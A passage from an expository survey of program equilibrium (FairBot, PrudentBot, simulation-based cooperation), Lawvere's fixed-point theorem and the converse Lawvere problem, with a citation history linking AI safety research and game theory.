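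PrudentBot's second test also requires a proof that a search fails, because FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot only when its search for a proof fails. Without limits, PrudentBot could use PA+1 for this test. With one common limit k, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot(k) and with its own copy if proofs of failure fit within the limit. If those proofs don't fit, all of these programs defect. FairBot's cooperation with itself survives limits on computation, but PrudentBot's cooperation may not unless its second test has a larger limit.

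### Running the opponent instead

Two programs that simulate each other can loop forever, but a little randomness prevents this. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's code against its own and copies the opponent's move. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, except that it copies a simulated move rather than the one from the last round.

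When two copies meet, each program in the chain of simulations has a chance ε of ending it. The chance that more than n programs run is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.1, an average of 10 programs run, and more than 100 run only about once in 38,000 matches. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the move of the program it simulated, so both players cooperate.

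To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose Column switches to a program that defects with probability q against Row's. The payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0. Row simulates Column with fresh randomness, so Row defects with probability r = (1 − ε)q, independently of Column's real move. Column expects

3(1 − q)(1 − r) + 5q(1 − r) + qr = 3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q².

If ε is at most 1/3, neither term in q is positive, so Column can't get more than 3. If ε is above 1/3, the first term outweighs the second when q is small enough, and Column gains. Checking only constant defection would miss some of these gains, because q = 1 gives Column 1 + 4ε, which exceeds 3 only if ε is above 1/2. When ε is 0.4, always defecting earns 2.6, but defecting one time in six earns about 3.02.

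Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. It also cooperates with CooperateBot, a weakness Oesterheld discusses in a podcast interview, AXRP's *49* (2026). But Cooper and colleagues point out that it works even against programs about which it may be impossible to prove anything, such as large neural networks. It still has to run the opponent's code to the end, which against FairBot(k) means running the entire proof search.

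Taylor described a version for players with a reflective oracle. With probability ε it cooperates unconditionally, and otherwise it cooperates with the probability that the oracle gives for the opponent cooperating. Two copies cooperate with certainty, because each copy's probability of cooperating, x, must satisfy x = ε + (1 − ε)x, which holds only when x is 1.

### Three or more players

With three players, simulating both opponents can set off a chain of simulations that never ends. Each program launches an average of 2(1 − ε) others, and Cooper and colleagues show that if ε is below 1/2, the process ends with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 when ε is 0.1. Simulating one opponent at random works in some games, but not when a player must find out who defected first and punish only that player.

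In their solution, each program first draws a random number of earlier rounds. It then simulates all the players in those rounds, giving them shortened random sequences so that each simulated program has fewer rounds left to simulate. The result resembles a repeated game with a chance ε of ending after each round. If the programs store results instead of recalculating them, the expected running time is finite.

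If the programs share a random sequence, they can reach any payoffs that a shared lottery allows, as long as every player gets more than their security level. Without that sequence, they can reach fewer payoffs. Suppose one player departs from the intended strategy with probability q, and each of the others independently notices with probability q and then punishes. Apart from borderline cases, programs without the shared sequence can sustain the intended payoffs only if some choice of punishments makes every such deviation unprofitable.

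A game between three pirates shows how this condition can fail. If all cooperate, each gets 10 gold pieces. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. Suppose the first pirate defects with probability 3/4, using a random draw. The draw comes out the same in every round that another pirate simulates. Each of the others notices with probability at most 3/4, and often they don't both notice. The first pirate averages 10.75 if they respond with lawyers and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting, both more than the 10 from cooperating.

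Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that only run their opponents' code cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates. Tennenholtz's method of comparing the programs' text can sustain it, because the comparison detects any change to a program with certainty.

Other designs do better in some games. In one example, the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second, who then receives $6 and can keep it all or return $4. Suppose the second player's program is greedy and keeps it all with probability g, and is otherwise fair and returns $4. If the first player's program simulates it once and sends the money only if the simulated player is fair, the second player expects (1 − g)(2 + 4g), which peaks at $2.25 when g is 1/4. If the first player's program instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the second player expects (1 −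 g)²(2 + 4g), which is never more than the $2 from always being fair. The second player's program doesn't need to simulate anyone, so both simulations always finish.

### Different kinds of program together

Oesterheld found in a 2022 note that programs can cooperate even if their programmers work separately and choose different methods. Suppose FairBot(k) meets the ε-program and looks for a proof that the ε-program is certain to cooperate. If such a proof exists within the limit, FairBot(k) cooperates. The ε-program then cooperates too, either outright or by copying a simulated FairBot(k). The proof system can verify this reasoning, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem the proof exists once k is large enough. Neither player can gain by switching programs if ε is at most 1/3.

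Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which kinds that earned more than average became more common. They assumed that k is large and that, in the unsolved matches, proofs of failure don't fit within the limit. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation, sometimes with only DupocBot left and more often with a mixture that included CooperateBot and a version of tit for tat. When they assumed instead that proofs of failure do fit, 95.9% of the populations ended in full cooperation.

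Each program then received only partial information about which opponent it faced. It cooperated if the probability that it faced an opponent with which it would normally cooperate met a set threshold. With a threshold of 80% and information based on how the programs behave, no population reached full cooperation when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but every population did at 48%. Programs that required certainty reached full cooperation only when they could identify their opponent exactly.

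## Is there one theorem behind these results?

Two FairBots cooperate because of a self-referential sentence, whereas Anderlini's theorem and the belief paradox use self-reference to reach a contradiction. In 1969 F. William Lawvere published a fixed-point theorem that covers both uses. Its proof for ordinary sets takes four steps.

Let A and B be sets. Suppose each element of A labels a function from A to B, and every function from A to B has at least one label. Write f(x, y) for the value at y of the function labelled x. The theorem is that under these conditions every function α from B to B has a fixed point.

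1. Define p(x) = α(f(x, x)). In other words, apply the function labelled x to its own label, then apply α to the result.
2. Since p is a function from A to B, it has a label. Call it a.
3. The function labelled a is p, so f(a, a) = p(a).
4. By the definition of p, p(a) = α(f(a, a)). So f(a, a) is a fixed point of α.

Equivalently, if some α has no fixed point, A has too few elements to label every function from A to B. For example, let B contain just "yes" and "no", and let α swap them, so that α has no fixed point. Each function from A to B picks out a subset of A, so A has more subsets than elements, which is Cantor's theorem.

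### Russell, Tarski and the halting problem

Noson Yanofsky's survey of 2003 derives many other results from the same argument. In these three examples, α again swaps two opposite answers:

- **Russell's paradox.** Let sets be the labels, and let f(x, y) be "yes" if y is a member of x. Then p picks out the sets that aren't members of themselves. If they formed a set a, it would be a member of itself exactly when it wasn't.
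- **Tarski's theorem.** Number the formulas of arithmetic that have one gap, and let f(x, y) be "true" if formula x is true when we fill its gap with y. If a formula could pick out the true sentences, another formula could express p, which is true of x when formula x is false of its own number. Filled with its own number, that formula would be true exactly when it was false.
- **The halting problem.** Let f(x, y) be "yes" if program x halts on input y. If a program could decide halting, another program could carry out p. That is the contrarian program from the halting proof, which does the opposite of whatever is predicted of it.

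In the last two examples, the labels cover only the functions that formulas can express or that halting programs can compute. If p belonged to this limited class, the argument would still lead to a contradiction. The labels cover the class by definition, so p must lie outside it.

Lawvere stated his theorem in category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the maps between them. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* gives this general version. The maps can be restricted to continuous functions, for example, or to computable ones. This restriction makes a positive use of the theorem possible, because any set with two or more elements has a function that moves every element, but there may be no *continuous* function that does so.

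### From one player to two

Lawvere's theorem is about functions, but the belief paradox is about which states a player considers possible, so Abramsky and Zvesper restate the theorem for relations. Suppose a relation links each state in a set to certain states in the same set. A state represents a statement if it is linked to exactly the states in which the statement is true. If every statement in a class has a state that represents it, and the class contains the relational version of p, then every operation on truth values that the class allows has a fixed point. "Not" has no fixed point, so some statement has no state that represents it.

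The paradox involves two relations, since Ann's states see Bob's and Bob's see Ann's. Abramsky and Zvesper combine them into one by saying that Ann's state x *reaches* her state z if x sees some state of Bob's that sees z. Suppose that in x Ann believes that Bob assumes some statement about her. Then x sees at least one of Bob's states, and each one it sees in turn sees exactly those of Ann's states in which the statement is true. So x reaches exactly those states, and it represents the statement. The two-person paradox is then the one-person argument applied to "reaches", and the troublesome statement D is that Ann's state doesn't reach itself.

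The reduction also shows why the paradox combines "believes" with "assumes". Only Bob's state has to match the statement exactly; Ann just has to be sure that it does. The same holds for longer chains. If Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes a statement about Ann, following the three relations in turn leads to exactly the states in which the statement is true, provided nobody in the chain rules out every possibility. Abramsky and Zvesper prove that, if we may choose freely which statements count, belief is the weakest condition on the earlier links that always works.

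Their version of the argument needs only the logical terms "and" and "there is". Negation appears only as the operation that lacks a fixed point. The argument is therefore valid in many kinds of mathematics besides ordinary set theory. Karimi reports that Başkent gives a similar explanation for why the paradox still arises in a different logic.

Abramsky and Zvesper then use category theory to build models that are complete for a limited class of beliefs. A type is now a permitted set of combinations of the other player's strategy and type. The construction works like this:

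1. Give each player a single type, with no beliefs.
2. Replace Ann's types with all the permitted sets of Bob's strategies and current types, and replace Bob's types in the same way.
3. Repeat this, adding one level of beliefs each time.
4. After an endless run of stages, collect all the sequences of beliefs that fit together. Carry on from there if necessary, until another step adds nothing new.

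If the permitted sets are compact subsets of suitable spaces, the construction needs only one infinite sequence of steps. The result is closely related to Brandenburger and Keisler's complete model, but here every permitted belief belongs to exactly one type. If only finite sets are permitted, the construction needs a second infinite sequence of steps after the first. Larry Moss and Ignacio Viglizzo had already used this approach for type spaces, with probability measures in place of sets.

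### Ways to escape the contradiction

Lawvere's argument depends on three things: the values in B, the operations the language allows on them, and the class of functions the labels cover. A theory of players can avoid the contradiction by changing any of these.

| What changes | Example | Why no contradiction follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Values** | Mixed strategies | Swapping heads and tails leaves a probability of one half unchanged |
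| **Values** | Programs that may never halt | Adding one to "no answer" still gives "no answer" |
| **Values and operations** | Reflective oracles | No program can reliably detect an exact tie |
| **Operations** | Brandenburger and Keisler's positive language | The players can't say "not" |
| **Class covered** | Type spaces | The diagonal function isn't a belief |
| **Class covered** | Canning's solvable games | The contrarian opponent isn't allowed |

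Brouwer's theorem guarantees that every continuous map from the set of probability distributions over finitely many options to itself has a fixed point. A player's best response can jump when the other players' probabilities change slightly, so Nash used Kakutani's theorem, which allows a map to have a set of values at each point. At a jump, that set contains the best responses on either side and every mixture of them.

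Probabilities alone wouldn't be enough for reflective oracles to exist. The map that sends every probability up to one half to 1 and every larger probability to 0 has no fixed point, so a program that could apply it to its own probability of outputting 1 would cause a contradiction. The liar program is designed to do this, but it can't apply the map exactly at one half, where the map jumps, because the oracle may answer at random there.

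Removing "not" works for a different reason. Without "not", making a statement true in more cases never makes a longer statement that contains it true in fewer cases. Abramsky and Zvesper point out that a theorem of Tarski and Bronisław Knaster then guarantees a fixed point, provided the truth values form a suitable ordered structure.

Type spaces escape because they restrict which functions count as beliefs, more than because their beliefs are probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same universal set of types, and let f(x, y) be the probability that type x gives to the other player being type y. If α turns a probability b into 1 − b, then p(x) is 1 − f(x, x). Infinitely many types are certain that the other player's type differs from their own, so p equals 1 for all of them. No belief can give probability 1 to more than one type, so p isn't a belief and needs no label.

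### Where Löb's theorem fits

The proof of Löb's theorem uses Lawvere's argument in the forward direction, to obtain a fixed point. Let B be the set of sentences of Peano Arithmetic (PA), where two sentences count as the same if PA proves them equivalent. For a fixed sentence P, let α turn any sentence S into "if PA proves S, then P". Let the labels be the numbers of formulas with one gap, and let f(x, y) be the formula numbered x with its gap filled by the number y.

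PA can describe how to fill a gap, so p is itself a formula with a gap and has a number. The theorem then gives a fixed point of α, a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Löb's proof starts from this sentence, which is constructed with the same template trick.

Lawvere's theorem supplies only the sentence L in Löb's proof. The rest of the proof uses the three rules about provability, and those rules determine whether two FairBots cooperate. In a match between them, the sentence "both cooperate" is equivalent to its own provability, so it is a fixed point of "it is provable that". Proving that they cooperate also requires Löb's theorem.

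### The converse Lawvere problem

AI safety researchers have tried to connect the theorems of Lawvere and Brouwer. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) asked whether there is a space X with a continuous surjection from X onto the space of continuous functions from X to the interval from 0 to 1. He and his colleagues called this the converse Lawvere problem. Lawvere's theorem does not rule out such a surjection, because every continuous map from the interval to itself has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem.

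Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, wanted X to be a space of agents. Each agent observes one other agent and then chooses between two actions. For each agent it might observe, its policy gives the probability of taking the first action. Policies should be continuous, so that a small change in the observed agent changes the response only slightly. A small change in an agent should also change its own policy only slightly. For every continuous policy, there should be an agent that carries it out. A space that met these conditions would also let us derive Brouwer's theorem for the interval from Lawvere's.

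The usual diagonal argument doesn't rule out such a space, because it needs a continuous map from the interval to itself with no fixed point, and there isn't one. The argument does rule out the same construction with a circle in place of the interval, since a rotation can move every point of a circle. Garrabrant recommends a quick check based on this: if a proposed construction would also work for a circle, it must be wrong.

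He had first asked for a stronger version, with exactly one agent for each policy and closeness preserved in both directions. Sam Eisenstat showed that this is impossible, because Lawvere's proof would then give a continuous way to choose a fixed point for every continuous map from the interval [0, 1] to itself. The map that adds t to a number and cuts off the result at 0 and 1 has 1 as its only fixed point when t is slightly positive, and 0 when t is slightly negative. The chosen fixed point would therefore have to jump as t passed zero, even though the map changes continuously.

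In the comments on the post, David Simmons proved that X can't be a locally compact Polish space, a class that includes the line, the plane and all other finite-dimensional Euclidean spaces. His proof builds a policy that needs more precise observations than the proposed labelling allows. Counting policies shows why precision is a problem. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no policies that depend on ten bits of an opponent's description, so specifying one takes 1,024 bits. An opponent that reads only ten bits can't distinguish most of the agents that follow these policies.

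Another commenter objected that continuous agents can't play matching pennies perfectly, because the best response switches abruptly between heads and tails. The loss can be very small, though. If Even shifts steadily from tails to heads as Odd's probability of heads rises from 0.49 to 0.51, it loses at most half a cent per game on average compared with a best response. Still, the original puzzle about rational players involved exact best responses, which reflective oracles provide.

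### A FairBot that always matches its opponent

Garrabrant (2017), in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, asks for a stronger property. For any continuous way of assigning a policy to each agent, some agent should already have the policy assigned to it. With this property, we could assign to each agent B the policy of cooperating with every opponent A exactly as often as A cooperates with B. Some agent would already have its assigned policy, and that agent would be a true FairBot.

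The same property allows an UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability 1 − x if its opponent cooperates with probability x. When FairBot plays UnfairBot, FairBot's probability of cooperating must equal both UnfairBot's probability and one minus that probability, so both cooperate with probability one half. If each bot had to either cooperate or defect with certainty, no pair of actions would satisfy both rules.

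Garrabrant points out that reflective oracles make a true FairBot possible. Its program uses the oracle to cooperate with the same probability as its opponent. When it plays a copy of itself, any shared probability is consistent, so the outcome depends on the oracle. Löb's theorem, by contrast, implies that two ordinary FairBots cooperate.

### Has anyone solved it?

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, claims that no space X has the property Garrabrant asked for. The proof seems to have a gap. It relies on a continuous map from the interval to itself that has no fixed point in a model of RCA₀, a weak system in which, roughly, only computable objects need exist. But RCA₀ proves the intermediate value theorem, so every such map has a fixed point there, and maps without one appear only in two or more dimensions.

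McCallum also claims to derive Brouwer's theorem from a generalised version of Lawvere's. He uses a set of uncountably long strings of zeros and ones, with two notions of closeness. The labelling is continuous under the finer one, but the policies must be continuous under the coarser one. The diagonal function uses each string as both a label and an input, so it may not be continuous under the coarser one. The argument therefore needs an extra condition that doesn't follow from having a continuous surjection, as *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) emphasises.

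For the interval, McCallum's strings can't meet this condition. The condition requires f(x, x) to be continuous in the coarser sense, which means that some finite set of bits determines f(x, x) to within 0.1. A policy can read those bits and output 1 if the estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise. This policy is continuous because it depends on finitely many bits, but it never equals f(x, x), so it has no label and the diagonal argument applies again. The argument works because a continuous function on strings can jump between 0 and 1, which is impossible on an interval.

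The original problem therefore still appears to be open, but two closely related problems have been solved. If we replace continuous functions with functions that programs can compute using a reflective oracle, the programs can be the labels. Let f(x, y) be the probability the oracle gives to program x outputting 1 on input y. If x might not halt, the oracle fills in the missing probability. Every function of this kind then has a label, so Lawvere's argument gives a fixed point for every map of the interval that such programs can compute. For any given continuous map, we can choose an oracle that lets them compute it.

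*The Countable Reals* (2024) connects Lawvere's theorem to Brouwer's in a topos, an alternative mathematical universe with its own logic. In this topos, the whole numbers label every function from the whole numbers to the interval, so Lawvere's theorem gives a short proof of Brouwer's theorem for the interval.

### How much does Lawvere's theorem explain?

Lawvere's theorem explains why similar proofs appear in logic, computing and game theory. It also gives a simple test for a proposed escape. If some allowed operation has no fixed point, the escape fails. But passing the test doesn't guarantee that a suitable labelling exists. The interval passes, yet Simmons showed that no locally compact Polish space can label all its continuous functions to the interval.

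The proof that reflective oracles exist relies on a generalisation of Kakutani's theorem, not on Lawvere's theorem. Deriving Brouwer's theorem from the existence of an oracle is therefore circular. Nash's theorem gets its fixed point directly from Kakutani's theorem, so it doesn't involve labels. Foster and Young's theorem belongs to neither family, because its proof depends on exact ties being improbable.

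Two main theorems therefore lie behind these results. Lawvere's theorem shows what self-reference implies once a system can represent its own functions, and Kakutani's shows that consistent probabilities exist. Solving the converse Lawvere problem would connect them only for the interval, where Brouwer's theorem is already easy to prove. Nash's theorem needs many dimensions, because even a single mixed strategy over three actions has two independent probabilities.

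## Which side used the other's work?

The safety researchers took two of their main problems from game theory: how programs that read each other's code can cooperate, and how Bayesian players can have a grain of truth. They made less use of its theorems. The later researchers known to have used the safety researchers' results work mostly on AI and computing.

A paper may cite another work because its proof depends on a theorem from that work, because it takes a problem from that work and solves it by other means, or only to mention that the work exists. The texts and reference lists of the four main safety papers show which of these reasons applies to each citation. They can't show who cited the four papers later, so the evidence for borrowing in the other direction is weaker.

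| Paper | Results it relies on | Problem it shares with game theory | Works it mainly cites or discusses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barasz and colleagues | Löb's theorem and provability logic | Cooperation between programs that read each other's code | Anderlini, Canning, the commitment folk theorem |
| Fallenstein and colleagues | Nash's theorem and Ky Fan's fixed-point theorem | Machines that predict each other while playing | Binmore |
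| Leike and colleagues | Optimality of Thompson sampling | Kalai and Lehrer's grain-of-truth problem | Nachbar, Foster and Young |
| Wyeth and colleagues | Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem | The same grain-of-truth problem | Nachbar, Foster and Young |

### What the safety researchers borrowed

Barasz and colleagues took their setting from Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz, and put Tennenholtz's term "program equilibrium" in their subtitle. They designed FairBot to overcome CliqueBot's main weakness, which is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. They mention the commitment folk theorem only in a list of results that followed Tennenholtz's, next to one by Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz on cooperation that is safe from groups of defectors. They object that these approaches severely restrict who can cooperate, in the extreme case to identical programs. This objection fits CliqueBot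 better than the devices in the commitment folk theorem, which can differ in their numbers and fallback actions as long as they propose the same lottery.

Barasz and colleagues base their proofs on Löb's theorem and on results in provability logic from a short introduction that Per Lindström published in 1996, and they use no theorem from game theory. They mention Anderlini and Canning once, to say that their own difficulties in defining a best program are similar to the two economists' impossibility results. Their argument that no program does best against every opponent resembles Anderlini's, since both use an opponent designed to defeat a given program X. In Barasz and colleagues' version, that opponent cooperates with every program except X.

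Barasz et al. (2014) and Fallenstein et al. both quote Binmore's 1987 article, including his suggestion that machines could exchange their code numbers before play. Barasz et al. start the quotation earlier, where Binmore says that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently. He compares a player who can't to a bridge expert who keeps losing and blames the others' mistakes, and says that rational behavior should include "the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". PrudentBot has this capacity, since it defects against CooperateBot.

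The 2015 quotation goes on to include Binmore's conclusion that a machine can't "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". Fallenstein and colleagues use this to state the problem, and none of their proofs depends on it. Fallenstein and Christiano worked on both papers, which probably explains why both quote the same passage. Both reference lists include only the first part of Binmore's article, although he modelled players as computing machines in the second part.

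Fallenstein and colleagues use Nash's theorem to prove that a finite set of oracle questions has consistent answers. They turn the questions into a game, which must have an equilibrium, so consistent answers must exist. Their reference list doesn't include Nash's paper, presumably because the theorem is so familiar. It cites textbooks by Roger Myerson and David Kreps for classical game theory and economics. You also can't tell from the list that Fallenstein had taken the idea of random answers from mixed strategies in 2014. So a reference list can understate how much a paper draws on another field.

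Fallenstein and colleagues also compare their oracle with an idea discussed by the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, who asked whether an action still looks best once the player treats choosing it as evidence. If Even plays matching pennies against Odd, an accurate predictor, choosing heads is evidence that Odd will play tails. Even would then prefer tails, so heads fails the test, while tossing a fair coin passes. The oracle's rules place a similar condition on all the players at once, but Fallenstein and colleagues present this only as a parallel.

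Leike and colleagues may have come to Kalai and Lehrer's problem through computer science. They cite question 5j on Marcus Hutter's 2009 list of open problems about learning and intelligence for the problem's name, and a textbook on multi-agent systems by the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown for the small examples already known. Their main result uses the idea of an ε-Nash equilibrium, but its proof relies on an earlier theorem by Leike, Hutter, Tor Lattimore and Laurent Orseau that a single learner using Thompson sampling eventually does almost as well as possible in a wide range of environments. They mention the impossibility theorems of Nachbar and of Foster and Young without explaining how their own class of strategies avoids them.

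Wyeth and colleagues do explain this, and their proof that their players approach an equilibrium depends on Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. They show that the players meet the theorem's conditions, then take its conclusion directly from the 1993 paper.

They also use a theorem by Harold Kuhn, which Robert Aumann extended to infinite games in 1964, to replace a player's uncertainty about several strategies with one strategy that randomises. Suppose Even thinks Odd is equally likely to be playing "always heads" or "always tails". Even can make the same forecasts by imagining that Odd tosses a coin in the first round and repeats the result forever. Each player can likewise use the single strategy ζ to represent uncertainty about every strategy in the reflective class.

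### Who took up the safety researchers' results?

Cooperation by proof has reached academic computer science. Cooper and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, describe it as one way to make Tennenholtz's equilibria less fragile, but they study an alternative they consider more practical, programs that simulate one another. They ask whether these programs can achieve everything that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows. They also use the names CliqueBot and FairBot, which the safety researchers Barasz and colleagues introduced, and call Oesterheld's simulating program εGroundedFairBot.

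Other researchers have used the bounded version of Löb's theorem in their own proofs. Oesterheld used it in his 2022 note on cooperation between different kinds of program, and Duclaux and colleagues used it to settle matches that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open.

Levine presents the FairBot theorem to mathematicians with no experience in AI safety and asks them to work out how long the proof search must be. He traces the study of programs that read each other's code to Howard and Tennenholtz, and names the 2014 paper's six authors beside the theorem. They credit the result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev, whom Levine does not mention.

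Hutter's name recurs in the later work on reflective oracles. Leike was at the Australian National University when he wrote the 2016 paper with Taylor and Fallenstein, and the three thank Hutter for his comments. Hutter, who works at that university and Google DeepMind, later co-wrote the paper by Wyeth and colleagues and the 2025 paper by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues. He also co-wrote the Self-AIXI paper, to which Wyeth and colleagues applied reflective oracles.

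These papers are all about AI, computing or mathematics. They don't show that economists, or the game theorists who study players' beliefs, have used either result. Finding out whether any have would require a search of citation indexes.

### People and venues in common

The two groups overlap. Christiano worked on reflective oracles at the University of California, Berkeley, and LaVictoire had a grant from the US National Science Foundation while working on the 2014 FairBot paper. Critch and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the same university, later studied programs that read each other's code.

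A short version of the oracle paper by Fallenstein and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of Logic, Rationality, and Interaction, a 2015 academic workshop in Taipei. Wiebe van der Hoek, one of the three editors, had written the academic paper on program equilibrium with Witteveen and Wooldridge. Barasz and colleagues had discussed that paper a year earlier. The extended version of the oracle paper doesn't cite van der Hoek's paper, even though both approaches can allow several consistent outcomes.

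Oesterheld's "Robust program equilibrium" appeared in *Theory and Decision*, which had published Howard's article on cooperation in 1988 and Anderlini's theorem in 1990. In the work on learning, Kalai and Lehrer posed the grain-of-truth problem in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, where Nachbar also published his impossibility theorems. Leike and colleagues presented their solution at the 2016 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, so economists who mainly read their own field's journals could easily have missed it.

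### Missing links

None of the four reference lists includes work by Harsanyi, Mertens and Zamir, or Brandenburger and Keisler. This is most surprising in the paper by Fallenstein and colleagues, because they set out to provide a foundation for classical game theory, where types are the usual way to describe what players believe about each other. They could prove their theorem without types because the oracle gives every player the right probabilities. Brandenburger and Keisler's belief paradox would have been a closer comparison than types, because it resembles the liar program.

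Fallenstein and Christiano knew of the work of Anderlini, Canning and Tennenholtz, since they had cited all three in the 2014 paper. The 2015 list omits them, although Anderlini's theorem is a precise version of the difficulty that Binmore describes in the passage they quote.

Another gap concerns learning. The most recent economics journal article that Wyeth and colleagues cite is Nachbar's from 2005. Their history of the grain-of-truth problem moves from Kalai and Lehrer's small example to a series of impossibility results, and then to reflective oracles. They say it took 22 years to find the first non-trivial class that works.

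Their list leaves out Foster and Young's work on hypothesis testing, Noguchi's 2015 result and Norman's 2022 result. None of these solves the problem as Wyeth and colleagues define it, which requires exact best responses in a class that contains every computable strategy. But Noguchi's Bayesian players come close to an equilibrium without the shared oracle that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify.

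These omissions are unexplained, but vocabulary may be part of the reason. Leike and colleagues compiled the glossary that Wyeth and colleagues later reprinted. Even a shared term such as "dominant" can mislead. Game theorists call a strategy dominant if it does at least as well as the alternatives whatever the other players do. Wyeth and colleagues call ζ dominant because of the probabilities it assigns to sequences of moves, and they warn readers that this is unrelated to the game-theoretic meaning.

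The researchers also had different aims. Barasz and colleagues say they drew inspiration from philosophical responses to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a person has to make a choice that someone else has already predicted. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to model an AI system as part of the world it acts on. Both groups needed to know what a particular program would do when it met another one. Mertens and Zamir wanted a space large enough to contain every coherent belief players might have about each other, whether or not any program could compute those beliefs.
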